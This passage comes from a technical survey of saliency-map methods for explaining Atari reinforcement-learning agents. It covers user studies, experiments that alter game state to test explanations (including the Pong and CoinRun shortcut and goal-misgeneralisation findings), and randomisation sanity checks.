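Some of the differences in game score are small compared with the variation between games and training runs. In Breakout, for example, the standard deviation was about 200 points. Still, the design with the highest Breakout score had the lowest NSS of the five in that game.

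Nikulin and colleagues also interpreted individual maps. In Seaquest, one agent's attention gathered around the oxygen bar as the oxygen ran out, and the submarine then surfaced. The attention weights and the behaviour together make it plausible that the bar influenced the agent, but confirming this would require holding the bar steady and seeing whether the agent still surfaced.

Nikulin and colleagues interpreted the attention of two Breakout agents differently. One agent's attention moved to the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, which they took as a sign that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. The other agent's attention stayed on the upper part of the screen after the agent had broken through. They speculated that this agent had no general idea of tunnelling and simply aimed where it had hit before. The attention weights can't establish either claim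 about what the agents knew of the task.

#### Similarity to human gaze during training

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents' attention with people's more systematically. They trained agents on six Atari games and drew the same kind of perturbation maps as Greydanus and colleagues. Agents reach situations that skilled people seldom do, so the researchers trained another network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look in the agents' frames.

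The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 afterwards. Networks with random weights therefore already had more than half the correlation of trained ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the similarity before training to simple visual features, such as contrast, that attract human gaze and also show up in an untrained network's maps.

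During training, the correlation between similarity to human gaze and game score averaged 0.813. Guo and colleagues say that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. But many things improve during training, so a correlation between two of them doesn't show that more human-like attention causes better play.

Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count in training. At 0.9, the maps were most similar to human gaze, and in one Seaquest frame the map highlighted an approaching enemy. At the usual 0.99, or at 0.9999, the maps highlighted the oxygen bar more. People seldom look at the bar, but they can remember roughly how much oxygen is left. An eye tracker doesn't record this covert attention, as Guo and colleagues point out.

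#### Why a match with gaze doesn't make a map faithful

A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, and faithful if it matches what changes the network's output. Comparing a map with human gaze measures plausibility but not faithfulness, because it doesn't test how the network would respond if the highlighted region changed.

Suppose a frame has four cells, with the ball in the first and the planted hint in the last, and the agent uses only the hint. A faithful map is (0, 0, 0, 1). A person playing the game looks at the ball, so this map gets an NSS of −0.58. The map (1, 0, 0, 0) gets 1.73, although it marks a cell the agent doesn't use. Choosing methods by their similarity to human gaze would therefore favour a method that doesn't show the agent's reliance on the hint.

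A map's similarity to human gaze can still tell us something about an agent if there are other reasons to trust the map. Guo and colleagues' study meets this condition because perturbation maps measure changes in the agent's output. Their results are evidence that the regions influencing agents become more like those people look at as the agents learn, but not that perturbation maps are faithful.

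Whose gaze one uses also matters. *CR-Eyes* (2026) describes a computer model of how people move their eyes while playing. In Asterix, the model scored 619, close to the non-expert human baseline of 620, but its gaze maps differed systematically from those in Atari-HEAD. The Atari-HEAD players scored 135,000 in that game, so some of the difference in gaze may reflect skill.

### Do the maps help people understand agents?

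Even a faithful map is a poor explanation if people can't learn from it. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by showing 31 students videos of their two Breakout agents, one trained with useful hint pixels and the other with random ones. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| Which agent is more robust? | Without maps | With maps |
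|---|---|---|
| The one with random hints (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The one with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18, and 67.7% of the students recognised that the cheating agent mainly used the hint pixels. Without them, the same percentage had thought it mainly used the ball. The maps therefore seem to have helped people discover a hidden influence on the agent.

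However, every student saw the videos without maps first, so the second answers also benefited from another viewing. Greydanus and colleagues don't report a significance test, and the totals aren't enough to calculate one because they don't show how many students switched in each direction. Suppose switches in either direction were equally likely. If seven students switched to the correct answer and none switched away, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1 in 64. If twelve switched to it and five switched away, the probability would be about 1 in 7. The students also judged the agents only in general terms and didn't predict what the agents would do.

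#### Predicting Ms. Pac-Man

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did ask people to predict an agent's actions. They masked one object at a time and calculated

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's forecast of total reward for its chosen action and s₀ is the frame without the object. If removing a ghost raises the forecast from 5 to 8, w is −3, which marks the ghost as bad for the agent. Greydanus and colleagues' measure is a squared distance, so it can't show this direction.

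Forty participants first watched short clips and judged whether a set of maps belonged to each clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the maps contained something people could recognise. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second.

In the prediction task, half the participants saw three maps after each clip and the other half saw ordinary screenshots. Both groups then predicted which way Ms. Pac-Man would go. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, but the difference wasn't significant. Given the reported standard deviations of 12.8 and 10.4 points, the effect size is about 0.13 standard deviations, which is very small.

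The averages combine situations in which the results differed. In one test, 75% of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that she would continue down towards the dots. In another, the screenshot group did better. Iyer and colleagues suggest that maps could help most when an agent doesn't act as a person would. The map group saw maps instead of screenshots, so it had less information about walls and what the objects were. A group that saw both would have been a better test of what the maps add.

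#### Describing and predicting a strategy-game agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study with 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to choose one of four areas to attack. One group saw only the game. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, bars that broke down the agent's forecast of future rewards, or both.

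The maps were made by changing the game's objects, such as by turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%. This avoids many of the problems with blurring and makes the agent's response easier to interpret. If people didn't benefit from these maps, unrealistic pictures probably weren't the reason.

At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. The last column of the table shows the share of the variation in scores that each comparison accounts for, calculated from the reported statistics.

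| Comparison | p-value | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and bars against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 0.086 | 2% |

The maps alone had no significant effect at the 0.05 level on how well people described the agent, though the result is compatible with a small benefit. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so this isn't a large imbalance.

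The prediction results were even less encouraging, as no group improved over time. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions. In three situations, the group with both maps and bars predicted worst and the group without explanations predicted best. Some participants complained of too much information. Yet in one difficult situation, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, while some who also had maps correctly reasoned that the agent's health affected its decision.

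#### Choosing the right moments to show

A map explains one decision, but people often want to know how an agent behaves in general. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined saliency maps with strategy summaries, which are short collections of clips from an agent's games. One kind of summary showed situations likely to occur in play. The other used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to pick varied situations in which the choice of action mattered, according to the agent's own forecasts. Each participant saw one kind of summary, with or without maps.

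The agents played Pac-Man. Participants compared two agents' performance, which tested whether they would trust the better one, and in a separate task described an agent's strategy. Those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries did significantly better on both tasks and were more satisfied with the explanations. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though it helped participants identify some of the information the agents used.

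So a person with time to look at ten situations may gain more from a better choice of situations than from added heatmaps. Huber and colleagues note that earlier studies of image classifiers found that maps improved predictions, but even with the maps, participants were right only about 60% of the time.

#### Understanding and confidence

These studies don't show that maps reliably help people predict what an agent will do. They also don't show that maps make people more confident without improving their predictions, because Iyer et al. and Anderson et al. don't report how confident participants were. Confidence would be worth measuring, since a convincing but misleading map could make someone more certain of a wrong prediction.

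Newer user studies examine other kinds of explanation, and some rely on ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, explains agents with diagrams of cause and effect. Its participants gave an average rating of 4.38 to a statement that they were confident the agents would act in line with the explanations. A high rating doesn't show whether that confidence was justified.

Other studies measure understanding and trust separately. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an Atari agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy, and rate their trust in agents' decisions in a separate task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, 37 of whom received explanations. The trial was designed to test whether participants could identify the causes of an agent's failures and whether they trusted it more. The same design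 would suit saliency maps, particularly if some agents relied on a shortcut the researchers already knew about.

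## Experiments that change the game

Changing the game is a direct way to test an explanation based on a saliency map. If a Pong agent returns the ball because it has learned to follow the ball, it should keep returning it when the opponent's paddle does something unusual. Atrey and colleagues used such changes to test the explanations people drew from saliency maps. Other researchers have since used them to find agents that play well for unintended reasons.

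### Explanations that few people tested

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. For 40 of those claims, researchers had used a saliency map to infer an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

| Type of map | Claims | Gave an explanation | Tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
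| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layers | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. When they inverted the aliens' triangular formation in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the aliens. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent didn't understand the importance of surfacing for oxygen. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

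Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against this. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every claim into the same form:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B

X is something in the game, R is what the agent supposedly represents, and B is the agent's observable behaviour. For the Breakout tunnel, X is the bricks, R is a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. The form shows that a bright area is evidence only about X, and that R and B need separate evidence.

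### Changing the game instead of the picture

A game stores where every object is and how it is moving. It draws each frame from this game state, and the network turns the frame into action scores. Perturbation methods alter only the finished frame, so blurring the ball there leaves it unchanged in the game state.

Researchers can intervene on a game by changing its stored state, and the game then draws a new frame as usual. If they move an enemy, it appears in the new place without smudges or leftover edges, and it can collide with the player there. Atrey and colleagues intervened on game state using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every part of the state.

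Even then, a change may affect more than the researcher wants. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

| Change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the concept being tested | Mirroring the Breakout screen |
| Fat-hand | Pixels, game state and the concept | Moving the player to a new position |

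The clearest test is to change the screen without changing what the objects on it mean, for example by mirroring it. A mirrored tunnel is still a tunnel, so an agent that has learned a general concept of tunnels should respond to it the same way.

### Moving the Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues found that saliency maps of their Breakout agent were bright around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. To test this, they shifted the bricks sideways and left the tunnel intact. If the idea were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right.

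The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the difference. Atrey and colleagues therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the original pattern didn't return. Mirroring the whole scene didn't preserve it either.

These results count against the idea that the highlight marked a general concept of a tunnel. They also fit the network's structure, since the head can weight a gap on one side differently from a gap on the other.

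But the experiment measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may have learned to aim at tunnels in the place where it usually dug them. It may even have aimed at the moved tunnel although the map had faded.

Atrey and colleagues tested input-gradient, perturbation and object-masking maps, but not Eigen-CAM, which might well have passed this test. In the classic Atari network, each filter uses the same weights everywhere, so moving the bricks by 8 pixels moves their activations by one cell. Except near the edges of the wall, the layer would contain the same activations in new positions. The SVD would then give nearly the same channel weights, and any highlight on the tunnel would move with it. The same would happen in a network with random weights, so passing the test wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything.

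### Altering the Amidar score

The Amidar experiment showed that the displayed score influenced the agent's play, but not what the agent used it for. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and reduced it by 1 to 20 at every step.

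The results are averages over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each. Rewards fell by different amounts while saliency barely changed, so how brightly the saliency map highlighted the score was a poor guide to how much changing the score would affect the agent's play.

They also correlated changes in reward with changes in saliency over time. For object-masking maps, the correlation ranged from 0.041 with the fixed score to 0.274 with the resets. They report in the main text that all but one of these correlations were insignificant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship was still weak, since even the highest correlation accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation.

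Even this weak relationship may come partly from how they treated early deaths. When an agent died, they carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps. A death would therefore move both measures away from the original run at the same time, whether or not saliency was related to the agent's decisions.

### Moving Amidar's enemies

Enemies near the player seemed brighter in the Amidar maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured enemies' saliency and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured again. The table gives the correlations between distance and saliency, where a negative number means closer enemies were brighter.

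| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Perturbation, ordinary play | Perturbation, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that there was no substantial correlation. This is mostly right for object masking. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35.

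In the perturbation maps, however, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were close to the player in ordinary play (p < 10⁻⁸ for each), so the impression had some basis. The method itself may have produced this pattern, since blurring an enemy next to the player also blurs part of the player. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship remained only for enemy 1 (p = 0.01). Because enemy 1 was salient most often, it supplied the most data, and a weak effect for the others could have gone unnoticed.

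The experiment tested whether saliency depended on the distance to enemies, not whether the agent avoided them. An agent could dodge every nearby enemy without the saliency map getting brighter.

For all three experiments, Atrey and colleagues trained a single agent per game with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They call this choice arbitrary because they were mainly proposing a method. One agent per game is enough to show that a convincing explanation can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

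### The Pong agent that follows its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut by reading the decisions of their agent that works from a list of objects. The agent calculates relations between the objects, such as distances, and uses a decision tree to choose an action. In one frame, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

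Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle was the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen. Like the convolutional agents, this agent fell to the level of random play when the researchers hid the opponent. Leaving the opponent off the list did not lower the average score in ordinary Pong (17.5, compared with 17.2 when the opponent was on the list).

The convolutional agents have no tree to read, so the evidence that they took the same shortcut comes from changing the game. Blüml and colleagues report scores for agents trained with six algorithms, in ordinary Pong and in the version where the opponent's paddle stops while the ball travels towards the agent. Random play scores about −20.7 in ordinary Pong.

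| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The change doesn't make the game harder. The ball stays visible, and the opponent has to catch up once the agent returns it. An agent that used only the ball and its own paddle would play the same way, so the five large drops show that the opponent's paddle strongly influenced those agents.

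IMPALA's agents lost only 3 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest in one place that IMPALA's network made its agents more adaptable and in another that its training method did. Their experiments don't test the two explanations separately.

### The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin. The program generates levels with different obstacles, and agents learn to play nearly optimally on all of them with enough training.

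In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end, and the difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

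Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's value estimate was far higher near the end of a level than in other places, and they could see no effect of the coin on it. Their input-gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which was a useful hint that the network valued something other than the coin.

But the same map would have been misleading about the policy. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate had become tied to the wall. A map of one output can therefore mislead readers about the other, even in the same agent.

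Another of their experiments shows a limit of heatmaps in general. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent had mainly learned to look for the colour. In the original maze, the colour and the shape were in the same place, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap would have highlighted that place without showing whether the colour or the shape mattered.

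### Modified versions of Atari games

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool for making such changes to the standard Atari games. The source code of these games isn't public, so the tool overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. By 2025, it offered over 224 variations of more than 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 of these games for 30 episodes of each version, without further training. The table shows some of the results.

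| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player's figure red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

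In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. The DQN agent scored nothing when the cars didn't move, even though crossing is then trivial. It may have learned moves that depended on the traffic, such as waiting for a car to pass, but the score alone can't confirm this.

The Kangaroo result is different because the agents that punched monkeys had learned what the reward favoured, and the reward itself was at fault. The player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo at the top of the screen, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys brings more reward than climbing. The agents scored almost zero without monkeys, so they hadn't learned to reach the top.

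*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, which isn't possible by editing the console's memory. PPO agents trained on the ordinary versions of 15 games did worse under most of the changes, including some that simplified the game or only replaced the pictures of objects.

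But a drop in score doesn't always reveal a shortcut. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy. For example, one version of Asteroids punishes shooting. An agent trained without that penalty couldn't have learned about it, so a lower score doesn't measure how well it learned the original game. A smaller paddle in Breakout makes the game harder even for an agent that has learned the original perfectly.

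### Is the agent wrong, or is the game just unfamiliar?

A serious objection to these experiments is that a changed game may produce situations that never occurred in training. The agent's failure might then show only that neural networks behave unpredictably on unfamiliar input, and reveal little about how the agent normally plays. The JAXtari paper reports that policies don't transfer directly between separately written versions of the same game, because small technical differences disrupt them. It is also hard to see how learning something wrong about shields would explain why the DQN agent lost two thirds of its Space Invaders score after a one-pixel shift.

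#### Making the game easier

Blüml and colleagues respond by simplifying the games in ways that shouldn't lower a person's score. To test this, they had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play a modified version. Scores rose in 13 of the games, including Pong with the stopping opponent. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

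Everyone played the modified version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Still, the study is good evidence that most of the changes didn't make the games harder. It doesn't show that the changes were familiar to the agents. A person knows from ordinary life that a stopped car is easier to avoid than a moving one, while an agent trained only on Freeway may never have seen a road full of stopped cars.

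#### Comparing changes that are equally strange

The Breakout scores suggest that unfamiliarity alone did not cause the failures. The PPO agent scored 413 with red bricks and 4 with a red paddle and ball, although both changes were new to it and the bricks cover far more of the screen. It evidently depended more on the appearance of the paddle or the ball than on the colour of the bricks.

The same comparison would strengthen the evidence from Pong. Hiding the opponent's paddle and hiding the score both create pictures the agent has never seen. If hiding the paddle ruins the agent's play but hiding the score does not, the unfamiliar picture is a less likely explanation for the failure.

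Agents that receive a list of objects provide another comparison, because new colours and shapes can't confuse them if the list contains only positions. Blüml and colleagues found that recolouring hardly affected such agents, but that most changes to how the games worked lowered their scores considerably. Unfamiliar pixels can't explain those drops, although unfamiliar combinations of positions might.

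#### Looking for competent behaviour

The CoinRun agent went to the wrong place but jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, whereas a merely confused agent should play badly in general. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun agent's failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of ability.

They define the difference by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, which gives the path a probability p_agt(τ), averaged over possible goals. The other is that it is following a fixed rule that isn't directed at any goal, which gives p_dev(τ), averaged over possible rules. If the agent earns little reward but on average

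p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

then it is pursuing the wrong goal.

They tested the definition in a small grid world. One policy reliably walked to where the goal had been during training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a new position, and its probability was 0.067. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger games, so in CoinRun the researchers had to judge from behaviour whether a policy was pursuing a goal.

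By this standard, the CoinRun evidence is stronger than the Pong evidence. A Pong agent that loses 21–6 might have been following the opponent's paddle, or it might have stopped working. A researcher could tell these apart by recording where the agent puts its paddle. If the paddle lines up with the stopped opponent while the ball goes elsewhere, the agent is following the shortcut competently.

#### Staying close to the training data

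Some changes are much closer than others to what the agent has already seen. An opponent that stops moving still produces frames with a ball and two paddles, though in unusual combinations of positions, whereas an invisible opponent never occurs in ordinary Pong.

Researchers can avoid changing the game by choosing moments from ordinary play. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so its paddle and the ball are sometimes at different heights. Researchers could collect thousands of these moments and check which of the two the agent's paddle follows. The two heights have a correlation of 99.6%, so large differences would be rare, but every frame would come from the game the agent trained on.

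Researchers can also vary the training. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better at finding moved coins when just 2% of their training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. Like the original agents, these agents had never seen a coin in the other 80%, so an unfamiliar position alone doesn't make an agent ignore the coin. The original agents ignored it because their training had never separated the coin from the end of the level.

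This kind of training could also provide a test for saliency methods, including Eigen-CAM. One group of Pong agents would train against the usual opponent, and another against opponents that sometimes stop. The second group couldn't rely on the opponent's paddle to find the ball. Researchers could confirm the difference by testing both groups against an opponent that stops, then produce saliency maps for both on the same ordinary frames. A method that produced the same maps for both groups would be unable to detect the shortcut. JAXtari makes such an experiment fairly quick, because a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor.

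## Experiments that change the network, and proofs about attribution

Researchers can change the game to test what an agent has learned, and they can test the saliency method itself by keeping the frame the same and changing the network. If a map shows what a trained network relies on, it should change when they erase what the network learned in training.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

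Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the parameter-randomisation test and ran it on image classifiers.

1. Draw the saliency map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

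A random network has learned nothing, so a method that still draws the same map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

However, the result for Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure. One measure, SSIM, compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. On the Inception v3 classifier, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so two of them can look alike in most patches even if their bright areas differ.

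Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. Some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to this output. Even a network with a single random 3 by 3 filter produced maps that outlined objects. In an evenly coloured area, the filter gives the same response everywhere, so the gradient is the same for every pixel. At an edge, the ReLU passes some responses and blocks others, so the gradient changes. A Pong ball has sharp edges on a plain background, so a map from an untrained network may outline it.

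### Eigen-CAM in the randomisation test

The test predates Eigen-CAM, but the first part of the result follows from Eigen-CAM's formula. The table goes through the classic Atari network from the top layer down, for a game with six actions.

| Randomised so far | Share of all weights | Eigen-CAM map of the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.2% | Identical |
| And the 512-unit layer | 95.4% | Identical |
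| And the third convolutional layer | 97.6% | Can change |
| And the second | 99.5% | Can change |
| And the first | 100% | Can change |

The map doesn't depend on the head, so it stays exactly the same until 95% of the weights are random and the agent plays at random. A map from an earlier convolutional layer would stay the same even longer.

The map may still look sensible after the whole network is randomised. If the biases are zero, a random filter gives zero wherever the frame is black. On a black background, the map can then be bright only near objects, so it could still highlight the ball.

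Adebayo and colleagues' second test compares the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a normally trained one. Eigen-CAM has a better chance of passing this test, because training on shuffled labels also changes the convolutional layers. But a changed map would show only that the layers differ, not that the original map correctly identified what the network used.

### When the randomisation test misleads

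Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the regions a map marks as most important and measures how far the classifier's output falls. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly better than input gradients in the blurring test. Binder and colleagues give two main reasons why the tests disagree.

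The first is that noise gets an excellent score. Part of the SSIM formula for two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. If a method colours every pixel at random, its maps before and after randomisation are unrelated. The covariance is then about zero, and so is the whole fraction. The method appears highly sensitive to the network's weights, though it never used them. Input gradients are often noisy, which may explain part of their good result.

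The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and large activations tend to contribute more to the output whatever the weights above them are. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of ten activations is at least ten times as large as another group of ten, the smaller group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights. A faithful map of the partly randomised network should therefore keep some of the original map's highlights.

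Some networks also have connections that skip over layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 classifier, which has such connections, the classifier's output scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should barely change.

They conclude that the test can show whether a map changes at all under randomisation, but can't rank methods whose maps do change. This is a weak defence of Eigen-CAM, because a faithful map may keep some highlights but shouldn't stay identical when a new head chooses completely different actions.

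The theorem offers one reason why Eigen-CAM often highlights influential regions, since large activations tend to influence the output more under any head, even a random one. But a ball could therefore strongly influence an agent with a random head, so this kind of influence isn't evidence that the agent learned anything about the ball.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Input gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the sanity check on these pictures, and their maps highlighted the right object. Pong is more like these pictures than like a photograph of a single bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that some of its results depend on how one randomises the weights.

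### Testing perturbation maps on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the randomisation test on DQN agents. They chose two games that DQN plays well, Breakout and Space Invaders, and two that it plays badly, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. They tested five methods on 1,000 frames of each game.

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers a square patch and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
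- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which blurs a patch and combines the changes in all the action scores.
- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and gives more weight to those that leave a high Q-value.
- LIME divides the frame into segments, deletes different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.
- SARFA looks for changes that are specific to the chosen action.

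Most of the maps clearly depended on the trained weights. One of the three similarity measures stayed high for LIME, probably because LIME's maps of a frame always have the same segment borders.

The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. Covering patches with black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Measuring only the chosen action made the maps much more sensitive to the output layer, so their insensitivity came from how the method combines all the actions.

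A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change that blurring a patch causes in the 512 numbers that the output layer reads. If that layer has random weights with a mean of 0 and a variance of s², the expected saliency for n actions is

E[S] = ½ n s² ‖Δh‖²

So with any set of random weights, the map mostly shows where blurring changes the 512 numbers. The trained map probably shows the same thing, which would make the two look similar. For a single action, the change in the score is w·Δh, where w is that action's weights. New random weights can flip the sign of this change, so the single action's map changes much more.

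Greydanus and colleagues' maps may therefore partly show how much blurring disturbs the network in general, rather than what makes it prefer one action. Their agents were not DQN agents, so the effect may have been weaker. Their planted-hint experiment still supports the method, because it compared agents whose lower layers had also been trained differently.

### Scoring a map by uncovering the frame

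A map can change and still be wrong, so Huber and colleagues also measured faithfulness with an insertion score. They began with a fully covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, from most to least important according to the map. After each step, they recorded the network's output for the action it had originally chosen. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better.

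Suppose uncovering one quarter of the frame raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other three quarters have no effect. If the map ranks that quarter first, the output at the five points from fully covered to fully uncovered is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the area is 0.875. If the map ranks it last, the output is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and the area is 0.125.

A deletion score instead starts with the full picture and covers the most important pixels first, so a lower area under the curve is better. Huber and colleagues left this score out because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

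They covered the frames with either black or random pixels, then measured the Q-value, divided by its value for the original frame. They also measured the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the general value of the situation. The table gives the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, with a random map for comparison.

| Output and covering | Occlusion Sensitivity | Noise Sensitivity | RISE | SARFA | Random map |
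|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
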